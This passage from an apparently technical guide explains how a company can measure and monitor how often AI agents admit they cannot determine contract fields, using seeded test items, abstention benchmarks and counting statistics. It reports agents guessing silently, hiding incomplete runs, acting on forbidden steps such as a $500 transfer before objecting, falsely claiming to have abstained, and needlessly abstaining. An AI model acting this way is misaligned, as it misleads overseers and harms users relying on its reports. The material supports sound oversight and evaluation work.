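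A high share of undetermined items doesn't necessarily mean that workers disagree. According to *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, separate reviews of the same trials gave the same rating 90.4% of the time on the assignment question, but only 61.6% of the time on whether outcome data were complete. Trial reports often omit how the assignments were hidden, and reviewers can easily agree that this information is missing.

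In the firearms test that Scurich and Albright discuss, about 280 examiners compared three bullets with samples from a similar type of gun that had not fired them. About 48% of the answers were inconclusive, a third correctly ruled out the gun, and almost a fifth wrongly declared a match. Only 63% of the definite answers were right. By the 90% standard in the contract example, a typical examiner should have left these bullets open, so the undeterminable share was higher than the share examiners left open. The Houston laboratory recorded no wrong matches or exclusions, but 40.3% of its comparisons were inconclusive. It deliberately made many of its mock cases hard, so that figure is probably too high for ordinary casework.

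These figures show that it can be normal for skilled people working with poor evidence to leave 30% or more of items undetermined, and that two competent teams' shares can differ by a factor of two. An estimate from a single labeller therefore needs a wider margin of error than the sampling interval. The company can't use these figures to predict the share for its own contracts.

### The minimum abstention rate

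The company can also calculate how often an agent must abstain to meet a limit on errors. Suppose the agent would be right on a fraction *A* of all items if forced to answer every one, and the company accepts errors in at most a fraction *r* of the answers it receives. If the agent abstains on a fraction *s*, it answers 1 − *s* of the items, and at least (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) of all items must then have right answers. Abstaining can't create new right answers, so this quantity can't exceed *A*:

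(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) ≤ *A*, and therefore *s* ≥ 1 − *A*/(1 − *r*).

With *A* = 80% and *r* = 5%, the minimum is 1 − 0.80/0.95 = 15.8%. In the contract batch, the agent would get 160 of 200 fields right. It could answer at most 168 fields, with eight mistakes, and would have to leave 32 open. If it answered 169, nine would be wrong, an error rate of 5.3%. An agent with this accuracy that answers all 200 fields has missed the target, whatever it reports. When *A* is at least 1 − *r*, the formula gives zero or less and the agent doesn't have to abstain.

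The calculation assumes that *A* comes from similar items, that the agent gives the same answers when it is allowed to abstain, and that the company really enforces the error limit. The minimum is also achievable only if the agent abstains on its wrong answers first. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* calls this the perfect-ordering bound and gives four main reasons why real systems fall short of it:

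- Some items are ambiguous, so even the best possible answer is sometimes wrong.
- The model may be too limited to learn the right answer, and may be confidently wrong.
- Its confidence scores may rank some wrong answers above right ones.
- A threshold chosen from a small sample will be slightly off.

The shortfall can be large. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that lost 52% of its right answers when it cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. It then answered about 38% of the questions, 36% correctly, and abstained on the other 62%, whereas the formula gives a minimum of 21%.

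No fixed correction would close this gap, because ranking ability varies by task. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked small open models to judge their own multiple-choice answers. Qwen-7B's AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.89 on difficult science questions and 0.67 on questions about common misconceptions. With the same prompt, TinyLlama-1.1B scored 0.36 on the misconception questions, worse than chance. These models are far weaker than current agents, but the difference between tasks is a reason to measure ranking on the contracts themselves. Dong and Shinnou's procedure sometimes finds no threshold that meets the error limit, and then reports that the limit is unattainable.

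The minimum abstention rate differs from the undeterminable share because it depends on the agent's accuracy. A weak agent has to abstain on many fields that a careful worker could settle, while a strong one may meet the error limit even though it guesses. Suppose 8% of fields are undeterminable, the agent is right on 98% of the others, and half of its guesses are correct. Then *A* is 94.2%, and with a 5% error limit the minimum is only 0.9%, or about two fields in a batch of 200. If the company counts every guess on an undeterminable field as an error, even an agent that makes no other mistakes has an *A* of 92%. The minimum is then 3.2% with the same limit, and 8% if the company tolerates no errors. An abstention rate below the minimum proves that the agent exceeded the error limit, but a rate above it doesn't show that the agent abstained where it should have.

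### When the share changes or is zero

An estimate goes out of date when the inputs improve. Rademaker and colleagues found that 44% of ratings were "unclear" for medical trials published up to 1995, compared with 35% for trials published from 2010 onwards. Journals adopted guidelines for reporting trials during that period. Most of the drop came from certain questions. The share of "unclear" ratings fell from 65% to 38% for how researchers generated the random assignments, but only from 45% to 43% for selective reporting of results.

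If the company buys a better scanner, it should expect fewer illegible fields but just as many contradictory amendments. A monitor that kept using the old 8% would start to flag honest reports. The company should label a new sample after any change to the scanner, the text extraction software or the mix of suppliers. It should also label a smaller sample regularly, though small samples detect only large changes. For example, if three of 100 new fields are undeterminable, the estimate drops to 3%, but the confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5% and still includes the old 8%.

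For some tasks, the true share of undeterminable items is zero. If the company exports a complete ledger from its own accounting system and asks the agent to add up the payments to each supplier, every total has an answer. A sample alone can't prove that the share is zero, because even if none of 300 labelled items is undeterminable, the true share could be as high as 1% (the 95% upper limit). The company therefore has to know it from how the inputs were made. Any "cannot determine" on such a task is a false abstention, and people make a few of those too. The firearms test included one bullet from a completely different type of gun, which 98% of examiners correctly ruled out, but about 1% answered "inconclusive".

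The company should therefore expect a report that lists no unresolved items in the ledger, and has no reason to be suspicious of such a report. The agent may still have stopped halfway through the ledger, so the monitor should also check the agent's log.

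## Measuring how readily an agent says it cannot determine something

The undeterminable share describes the company's documents. To know how its agent will handle them, the company also needs the admission rate and the false abstention rate. The admission rate here is the share of undeterminable fields that the agent marks "cannot determine", and the false abstention rate is the share of the other fields that it marks the same way. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the same two rates for questions put to a language model and calls them the abstention rate and the over-abstention rate.

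A raw count of abstentions mixes the two. Suppose two agents each process 200 contract fields, 16 of them undeterminable, and each leaves eight open:

| | Undeterminable fields left open | Other fields left open | Admission rate | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 16 | 0 of 184 | 50% | 0% |
| Agent B | 1 of 16 | 7 of 184 | 6% | 4% |

Agent A guessed at eight fields. Agent B guessed at 15 and sent back seven that were clear, about the same result as picking eight fields at random. A supervisor who sees only "8 unresolved" for each agent can't tell them apart.

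### Seeded pairs

To measure both rates, the company needs seeded items, which are fields with known correct outcomes planted among the agent's ordinary work. For example, it can take a contract that clearly states a 60-day notice period, make a copy with that line blurred, and put the two versions in different batches. The agent should answer "60 days" on the first and "cannot determine" on the second. If it says "cannot determine" on both, it is just cautious, and if it gives a notice period for both, it is guessing on the blurred copy.

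The field must be impossible to determine from the blurred copy. If another clause repeats the 60 days, a good agent will find it, and the company will wrongly record that the agent failed to say "I cannot determine this". Somebody who hasn't seen the original should therefore try to work out the field first. The company may also have test items in its records, such as contracts where staff searched thoroughly and still could not determine a field. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), which trains models to decide when to close an investigation, similarly takes its "cannot determine" labels from real investigation reports.

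Liu and colleagues used the same design for the 263 pairs of tasks in AgentAbstain (July 2026). In each pair, a detail in the request, the data or the tools makes the second task unfit to carry out. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy draft. In the second version, the file's metadata gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025, so the agent should stop and report the discrepancy. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% right.

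Across the 17 models, agents got both tasks right in 45.7% of pairs on average. They handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain, a gap of about 21 percentage points. Models with similar overall scores could behave quite differently:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
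| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The middle column is close to an admission rate. The first column is a less exact measure of false abstention, because some agents tried to act and failed partway through a long series of steps. Even so, a company that replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Opus 4.7 should expect its agent to admit more often that it cannot determine something, given the same documents.

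Agents got both tasks right in 67% of pairs when the second task lacked a necessary tool, but in only 28% when it contained conflicting evidence. Testing an agent only on contracts with blurred scans would therefore provide little evidence of how it handles contradictory amendments.

A company also cannot assume that a more capable agent will more readily admit that it cannot determine something. Within each model, success at the first task in a pair was nearly unrelated to success at the second. Newer Claude models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models did so by 22. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at abstaining.

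### Agents that act first and object afterwards

Liu and colleagues compared the agent's actions with its statements on tasks where it should have abstained. In 59.9% of these runs it held back and explained why. In 19.7% it went ahead without objecting, and in 17.8% it took no critical action but never clearly declined. In the remaining 2.6% (115 runs), it acted and then claimed to have abstained.

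In the flight example from the first section, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then transferred $500 anyway. These two models acted before objecting in roughly one in ten of the runs where they should have left the data unchanged.

A monitor that reads only the final message would count these as admissions. In the contract example, the same thing happens when an agent enters "30 days" in the table and mentions in its closing summary that the page was hard to read. Anyone who uses the table will see only "30 days", so the company should count the field as a missed admission. The agents that stopped without explanation cause the opposite problem, because they did no damage but also gave the monitor no admission to count.

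Some tasks had a problem that emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool result had shown the problem. Those gaps were ignored rather than unknowable, in the terms used earlier for cut-off input.

### Later models

The newest models in AgentAbstain are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others of that generation. It does not cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. Two studies from October 2026 include some of the models it leaves out, but neither repeats AgentAbstain's tasks.

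In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. One version of each question offered the correct answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so the model should abstain. When the correct answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

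Astra had the largest rise, 11.1 points, with an admission rate of about 74% on questions with no correct option and a false abstention rate of 63%. Most of its abstentions therefore had little to do with whether a correct answer was there, which can't be seen from the admission rate alone. Astra also had the highest overall score, with 54.1% of its responses correct, but a model that always abstained would have scored 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only other model with a statistically significant rise (10.8 points).

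The test probably overstates false abstention for document work. The models did not have the research papers, so a model that didn't know the answer had good reason to abstain even when the correct option was present, whereas a contract agent has the contract. Many papers call the admission rate "abstention recall", but Wilcox and colleagues use that term for a measure that also penalizes wrong answers to answerable questions.

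The other study, *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is closer to agent work. It uses 300 pairs of tasks in which the same action, such as a payment, is permitted in one task and prohibited in the other, and it removes facts such as the payment limit from the tool results. In one condition, the agent could recover the missing facts by querying a separate audit tool. Access to that tool reduced prohibited actions for all ten models tested, including GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. However, the models differed in whether they used it, and some still made the wrong decision after getting the facts. The model least affected by missing evidence was not the best at recovering it and acting on it.

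For the contracts, this means a field is undeterminable only if the agent cannot settle it with any of its tools. If the missing annex is in another folder that the agent can search, "cannot determine" is a false abstention, and the company should score it as one.

### Does doubt lead to abstention?

The evidence is mixed on whether agents have accurate confidence and whether they abstain when it is low. If both were true, a company could skip the seeded items and ask the agent how confident it is.

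*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these left out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, compared with versions without that training. Both reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. The models are old by now, so the finding is a reason to test reasoning agents rather than an estimate of how often they abstain now.

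In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five small open reasoning models unsolvable maths problems, such as a calculation with an operation that the problem never defined. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. On one set of these problems, the models did so between 17% and 54% of the time. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

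The models therefore encoded the difference in some form but often didn't report it. A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model could use the same information, but a second experiment suggests it sometimes could. In some runs, the models had repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit. When the researchers interrupted those runs and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at least once in more than half of them. A system that watched for the internal signal and prompted the model to stop raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while reducing its accuracy on solvable problems by only about one percentage point.

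Stated confidence can also be too high to be useful. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate run of the same model then inspected each finished piece of work and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
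| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |

The estimates were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. When the reviewer was asked to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

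Those agents would rarely abstain even if they followed Chow's rule perfectly, because their confidence seldom falls below the threshold. In the January 2026 study described earlier, Wang and colleagues found a separate weakness. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Applying the optimal rule from outside helped all ten models on the hardest questions, not only GPT-5-nano. But at high penalties every average score stayed below zero, the score for never answering, so the stated confidences were still too high.

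The main evidence on the other side is still the March 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, in which models used their internal confidence to decide when to abstain. But the models did not follow a stated threshold exactly. At a stated threshold of about 46%, GPT-4o should have answered when it was 80% confident, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer. It abstained too often, which is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues observed.

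The difference in prompts between the two studies probably explains much of this, but models also react differently to the same prompt. When Kumaran and colleagues urged models to play safe without naming a threshold, abstention ranged from 27% for Gemma 3 27B to 82% for DeepSeek, although every question had a correct option. The threshold prompt that worked on GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings with the same meaning, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

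A prompt that produces more abstentions doesn't necessarily produce better ones. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), adding a line to the prompt made open models abstain more often, but their abstentions still didn't follow the stated threshold. The company should therefore measure both rates again after any change to the prompt's wording, even one that seems trivial.

### How the form of the question changes the rate

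The answer options can matter as much as the instructions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) added "Unknown" as an option to questions that three models could often answer. On true/false questions, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On questions with four other options, no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset.

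Many of the abstentions on true/false questions were unnecessary. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect as offering "Unknown". One model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

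The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the true/false questions that were undeterminable (their admission rate) and on 34.5% of those that were determinable (their false abstention rate), so they were not choosing it blindly. If a contract agent had the same rates on a batch with 16 undeterminable fields and 184 others, it would correctly leave about 14 fields open and needlessly leave open about 63 more.

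The comparison does not show which feature of the format causes the difference. The true/false questions were logic puzzles, while most of the four-option questions tested science, medicine and general knowledge. Changing the true/false labels to A, B and C made little difference, so the labels are not the cause. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain it either, because the models also rarely chose "Unknown" on a hard set of four-option logic questions.

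The contract form contains both kinds of question. "Is there a price-adjustment clause?" is nearly a true/false question, while "Which country's law governs the contract?" has many possible answers. The agent may write "cannot determine" far more readily for the first kind, so the company should calculate the rates for each field as well as overall.

How abstentions are counted can change the result just as much. For one model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for explicit declarations found 1%. Kirichenko and colleagues used a model judge that agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses. That may be accurate enough to compare models with widely different rates, but not to reliably measure a false abstention rate of 1%. In the structured report described earlier, the agent must mark each field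 itself, so software can count the abstentions exactly.

These results mean the company can't take its agent's rates from a benchmark or measure them in a simplified test. The seeded items have to go through the same prompt, tools and report form as the real contracts. If the agent normally uses subagents, the test should too, because requiring subagents made admissions much rarer in OverclaimBench.

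### The contract test

The company picks 50 legible fields from 50 different contracts and makes a damaged copy of each contract. It blurs the value in 20 copies, removes the annex containing it from 15, and adds a contradictory amendment to the other 15. It varies the damage, because the same grey smudge on every copy could reveal the test, and adds only a few copies to each batch.

The 50 undamaged originals are too few to measure false abstention, since a single needless "cannot determine" would give a rate of 2%. The company therefore adds 250 fields that its labellers have already settled, for a total of 300. After the runs, it has these results:

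| Seeded fields | Number | Marked "cannot determine" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred value | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Missing annex | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Contradictory amendment | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| **All undeterminable fields** | **50** | **30** | **60%** |
| **Fields with a known answer** | **300** | **3** | **1%** |

The admission rate is 30/50 = 60%, and the false abstention rate is 3/300 = 1%. Before accepting the 60% figure, the company checks the logs for the 20 missed fields to confirm that the agent received some sign of the problem in each case. If the file reader silently dropped a blurred page, the agent could not have detected the problem, and the company should fix the reader and repeat that item.

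Both figures are still rough. The 95% Wilson interval is 46% to 72% for the admission rate and 0.3% to 2.9% for the false abstention rate. Even the narrower second interval leaves the number of needless abstentions uncertain, because the false abstention rate applies to most of the fields in a batch. If 184 of 200 fields can be settled, the interval corresponds to anything from less than one needless abstention to about five.

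The 60% also depends on the mix of damage the company chose. If contradictory amendments caused 60% of the undeterminable fields in its real contracts, and blurred values and missing annexes caused 20% each, the admission rate would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%. The company can seed the types in their real proportions or reweight the results like this. With only 15 or 20 fields of each type, the separate rates are even less certain than the total, so the company should keep adding a few seeded fields to later batches. The added fields also help it notice when a new model version or a small prompt change has shifted the agent's rates.

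## Testing a report against the expected number

The company now has rough values for three rates. About 8% of its contract fields cannot be determined, its agent admits this 60% of the time, and the agent needlessly gives up on 1% of the other fields. From these rates, the company can calculate how many admissions to expect in a batch and decide when a count is suspiciously low. The method uses batches because a single report without an admission is very little evidence of a problem.

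### What one silent report is worth

Suppose a supervisor receives a single report that admits no gap. In OverclaimBench, 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%) were incomplete, so that is the chance of a gap before the supervisor reads anything. Agents admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, which leaves 622 silent ones. Another 366 runs touched every file. If none of those reported a gap, there were 988 silent reports, and 622 of them (63.0%) came from incomplete runs. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

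P(gap | silence) = P(silence | gap) × P(gap) / P(silence) = 0.804 × 0.679 / 0.867 ≈ 0.630.

Silence lowers the chance of a gap by about five percentage points. It is weak reassurance, not evidence of a gap.

A silent report would be much more reassuring from an agent that admitted 95% of its gaps. The 774 incomplete runs would then produce only about 39 silent reports, and the chance that a run with a silent report had a gap would fall to about 9.6%. All the tested models admitted a far smaller share of their gaps. Silence lowers the chance of a gap from 61% to 48% for Claude Opus 5, and from 78% to 77% for GPT-5.6-luna.

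The calculation assumes that agents never report a gap after a complete run. Smyth and colleagues labelled those runs from the log alone and did not have the judge look for admissions in them, so nobody knows how often agents did this. If agents had falsely reported a gap after 5% of the complete runs, the 63.0% would become 64.1%. Silence would be evidence of a gap only if agents reported gaps more often after complete runs than after incomplete ones.

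The same reasoning applies to a single contract field. Before the agent reads it, the field has an 8% chance of being undeterminable. If the agent answers it, the chance falls to 0.08 × 0.40 / (0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.99), or 3.4%, so an answered field is a little safer than an average one.

If one field has no "I cannot determine this" note, the supervisor can suppose that it was legible. That is harder to believe of a batch of 200 fields without a single note. The company's labelled sample suggests that about 16 of them were illegible, so either this batch was unusually clean or the agent guessed.

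### The expected count

For a batch of *n* items,

expected count = *n* × (undeterminable share × admission rate + determinable share × false abstention rate).

The determinable share is one minus the undeterminable share. For the 200 contract fields, the expected number of admissions is 200 × (0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.01), or about 11.4. Roughly 9.6 of these are correct and 1.8 are needless.

The count will vary by chance. If every field independently has the same 5.72% chance of an admission, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the probability is about 0.07% for two or fewer admissions and 2.6% for five or fewer. A company that flagged every batch with five or fewer admissions would catch 87% of batches if the agent's admission rate had fallen to 10%, but only 35% if it had halved to 30%.

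The expected count also depends on the mix of documents in the batch. Given the shares for each document type, a batch of 36 plain typed contracts and four scanned ones should contain about seven undeterminable fields and produce about six admissions. Such a batch would produce two or fewer admissions about 5% of the time. A batch of ten typed contracts and 30 scanned ones should produce about 16 admissions.

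Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calculates the share of people who test positive from the share who are actually sick, the test's sensitivity (how often sick people test positive) and its specificity (how often healthy people test negative). The admission rate corresponds to sensitivity, and the false abstention rate to one minus specificity.

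They also run the formula backwards to estimate how many people are sick, a method called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Suppose the agent leaves five of 200 contract fields open. If its rates have not changed, about 2.5% of the fields were undeterminable and the batch was unusually clean. If the share was still 8%, the agent left only about 20% of the undeterminable fields open. The count fits both explanations equally well, so somebody has to look at the documents.

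When there are no admissions, the backwards formula gives a negative share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in model judges that check transaction agents. When the judge reports no failures, no statistical correction of its output can recover the true failure rate.

For some agents, the count is useless from the start. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the method fails when a positive result is equally likely for true cases and for others. Agent B in the previous section came close, leaving open 6% of the undeterminable fields and 4% of the rest. If the share of undeterminable fields rose from 8% to 16%, Agent B's expected count would rise only from 8 to 8.4, while Agent A's would rise from 8 to 16.

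### Usual and required behaviour

The expected count of 11.4 comes from the agent's own measured rates, so a count far below it suggests that something has changed, perhaps the model version, the prompt or the documents. This comparison can't reveal that an agent has always been overconfident, because such an agent's expected count would also be low.

To catch that agent, the company has to decide what admission rate it requires. If it wants the agent to admit 95% of gaps and accepts the 1% false abstention rate, the expected count is 200 × (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.01), or about 17. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same count:

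| Agent | Expected from usual behaviour | Expected from required behaviour | Actual count | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits 60% of gaps | 11.4 | 17.0 | 11 | No sign of change |
| Admits 60% of gaps | 11.4 | 17.0 | 2 | Something has probably changed |
| Admits 5% of gaps | 2.6 | 17.0 | 2 | Unchanged, and always overconfident |

The third agent's count is normal for that agent, but an agent that met the requirement would have a count of two or fewer only about four times in a million.

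The first row is less clear. An agent that admitted 95% of gaps would still produce 11 or fewer admissions in about 7% of batches, so one batch does not prove that this agent falls short. A total of 57 admissions over five batches would prove it, because the requirement implies about 85. The seeded items had already shown the shortfall more directly, since the agent admitted only 30 of 50 gaps. Comparing the real counts with the requirement is still useful, because an agent might behave better on seeded items than on ordinary contracts.

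### How many items a zero needs

A small batch will often contain no admissions by chance. If each item has a 5% chance of producing an admission, the probability of none in *n* items is 0.95ⁿ. For 20 items that is 36%, so a supervisor who treated every zero as a warning sign would flag about a third of normal batches of that size. The probability first drops below 5% at 59 items.

| Expected admissions per item | Items needed for a zero to be below 5% likely | Items needed for below 1% |
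|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |

The middle column is roughly three divided by the expected rate. This approximation comes from the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* explains with burglary reports: if none of *n* people report a burglary, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. That inference assumes people report truthfully. The company can't assume that of an agent, so it uses the rule in reverse, taking the rate from its own sample and checking whether a count of zero is believable.

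The size of the batch also determines how much a zero should change the supervisor's mind. Suppose the alternative to a normal agent is one that never says "I cannot determine this". That agent would always produce a zero in 20 items, while a normal one would do so 36% of the time, so the zero multiplies the odds in favour of the first agent by 2.8. A zero in 59 items multiplies them by about 21. If the supervisor had thought there was a 1% chance that the agent never admits this, that chance would rise to about 3% after a zero in 20 items, or 17% after a zero in 59.

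In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which a model gives no harmful answers. A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would produce a clean result only 0.5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a clean result would occur 59% of the time, so it is weak evidence. Kaur also argues that testers can't judge how much a null result shows unless they know how often their procedure detects a problem that is present. They can measure this on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but few laboratories report the figure. The contract company's seeded items provide the same measurement. Without them, the 5% in the table and the number of items needed would both be guesses.

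### When batches differ

The figures above assume the same expected rate in every batch. In practice, the rate can vary because one supplier sends clean files and another sends faxes. The software behind the agent can also vary. In OverclaimBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects with one hosting provider and 42% with another, a difference Smyth and colleagues consider material.

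Suppose the true rate still averages 5% but varies between batches according to a Beta(1,19) distribution, so that it is below 1% in about 17% of batches and above 10% in about 14%. The probability of no admissions in *n* items from one batch is then 19/(19 + *n*). For 59 items this is 19/78, or 24%, compared with 5% when every batch has the same rate. Getting it below 5% would take 362 items. With a narrower spread, Beta(5,95), the probability for 59 items is 9%.

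Spreading the items over several batches helps, because a very clean batch then affects only some of them. Under the Beta(1,19) distribution, 60 items from a single batch have a 24% chance of producing no admissions, compared with 8% for ten items from each of six batches. A supervisor who can check only 60 fields from an agent learns more by taking them from different suppliers.

The company can estimate the spread from its own records. When rates vary in this way, counts follow a beta-binomial distribution. According to *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), its variance is

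*nM*(1 − *M*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *M* is the average rate and *ρ* measures how much the rates vary. With 200 fields and an average of 11.4 admissions, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 3.3. If earlier batches show a standard deviation of 5, the variance is 25 instead of 10.8, and solving for *ρ* gives about 0.007. That looks tiny, but it raises the probability of two or fewer admissions from 0.07% to about 1.2%. The rule of flagging five or fewer, which should produce false alarms in 2.6% of normal batches, would produce them in about 10%. To stay below 5%, the company has to lower the cut-off to three.

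Running the agent several times on the same contracts is a poor way to enlarge the test. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven small and medium-sized open models, asking each model about every item ten times. On the balanced half-right, half-wrong set, ten answers to one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a statistical model treated the repeated answers as independent, its 95% intervals for one error rate missed the true value in all 42 settings. If the contract agent misreads a smudge as "30 days", it will probably do so again, so ten runs on six fields provide less information than one run on 60 fields.

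### Fields from the same contract

A test of the agent's count has to allow for the correlation between fields in the same contract, as does the estimate of the undeterminable share. If 60 fields come from 12 contracts and the correlation between admissions is again 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 60 fields are equivalent to about 27 independent ones.

Putting 27 into the formula for zeros gives a probability of about 25% at an expected rate of 5%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial calculation, which gives about 16% for the 12 contracts. That is lower than 25% but still more than three times the 4.6% for independent fields. The company would need 20 contracts, or 100 fields, to get the probability below 5%.

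Correlations of this size occur in model output. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 responses, 20 for each prompt, and measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so the responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage.

With few contracts, the estimate of the correlation is also unreliable. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests in which each person contributed several texts. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, one type of 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time after adjusting for the effective sample size, and 94.7% after a second adjustment for the number of people. For the 12 contracts, the second adjustment reduces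 the 27 effective fields to about 22. With 60 contracts, it would make little difference.

### Uncertainty in the estimates

The expected count of 11.4 is uncertain because the company estimated all three rates from samples. The low ends of the three 95% intervals give an expected count of about 5.5, and the high ends give about 22. That range is too wide, because the three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction. Combining their standard errors gives a range of roughly 7 to 16.

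The undeterminable share contributes the most to this uncertainty, and the other two contribute about equally. The company would therefore gain more from labelling another 300 ordinary fields than from doubling the number of seeded ones, at least for this comparison.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the usual intervals for disease rates ignore this uncertainty by treating the test's sensitivity and specificity as known. Simulation can account for it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran 10,000 rounds, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, then recalculating the result. Similarly, the company can repeatedly draw plausible values for its three rates, generate a count from them, and record how often the count is two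 or less.

An approximate calculation shows how each source of uncertainty affects the original figure of 0.0007:

| What the calculation allows for | Probability of two or fewer admissions |
|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.07% |
| Chance and uncertain estimates | 0.3% |
| Chance and variation between batches | 1.2% |
| All three | 2% |

Two admissions in 200 fields are still unusual enough for a closer look, but a normal agent would produce that count about once in 50 batches rather than once in 1,500.

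### Following the count over time

A small drop in the admission rate may never make any single batch low enough to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect such a drop by adding up the small shortfalls across batches. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page on quality control.

The company picks a reference value between the usual count and the count it wants to detect. If the admission rate halved to 30%, the expected count would fall from 11.4 to 6.6, so nine is a sensible choice. After each batch, the company subtracts the actual count from nine and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it turns negative. It raises a flag when the total exceeds a limit, say ten.

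| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Running total | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 |

A rule that flags five or fewer would flag none of these batches, but the chart raises a flag at the sixth. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar contrast in escalator maintenance records. A cumulative chart signalled a change by the 16th observation, while a chart that judged each observation separately never did.

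The limit determines how many batches pass, on average, between false alarms. If only chance affected the counts, a limit of ten would give a false alarm no more than once in several hundred batches. With the extra variation described above, false alarms would come much sooner. The company should therefore set the limit by simulating counts with the spread it observes.

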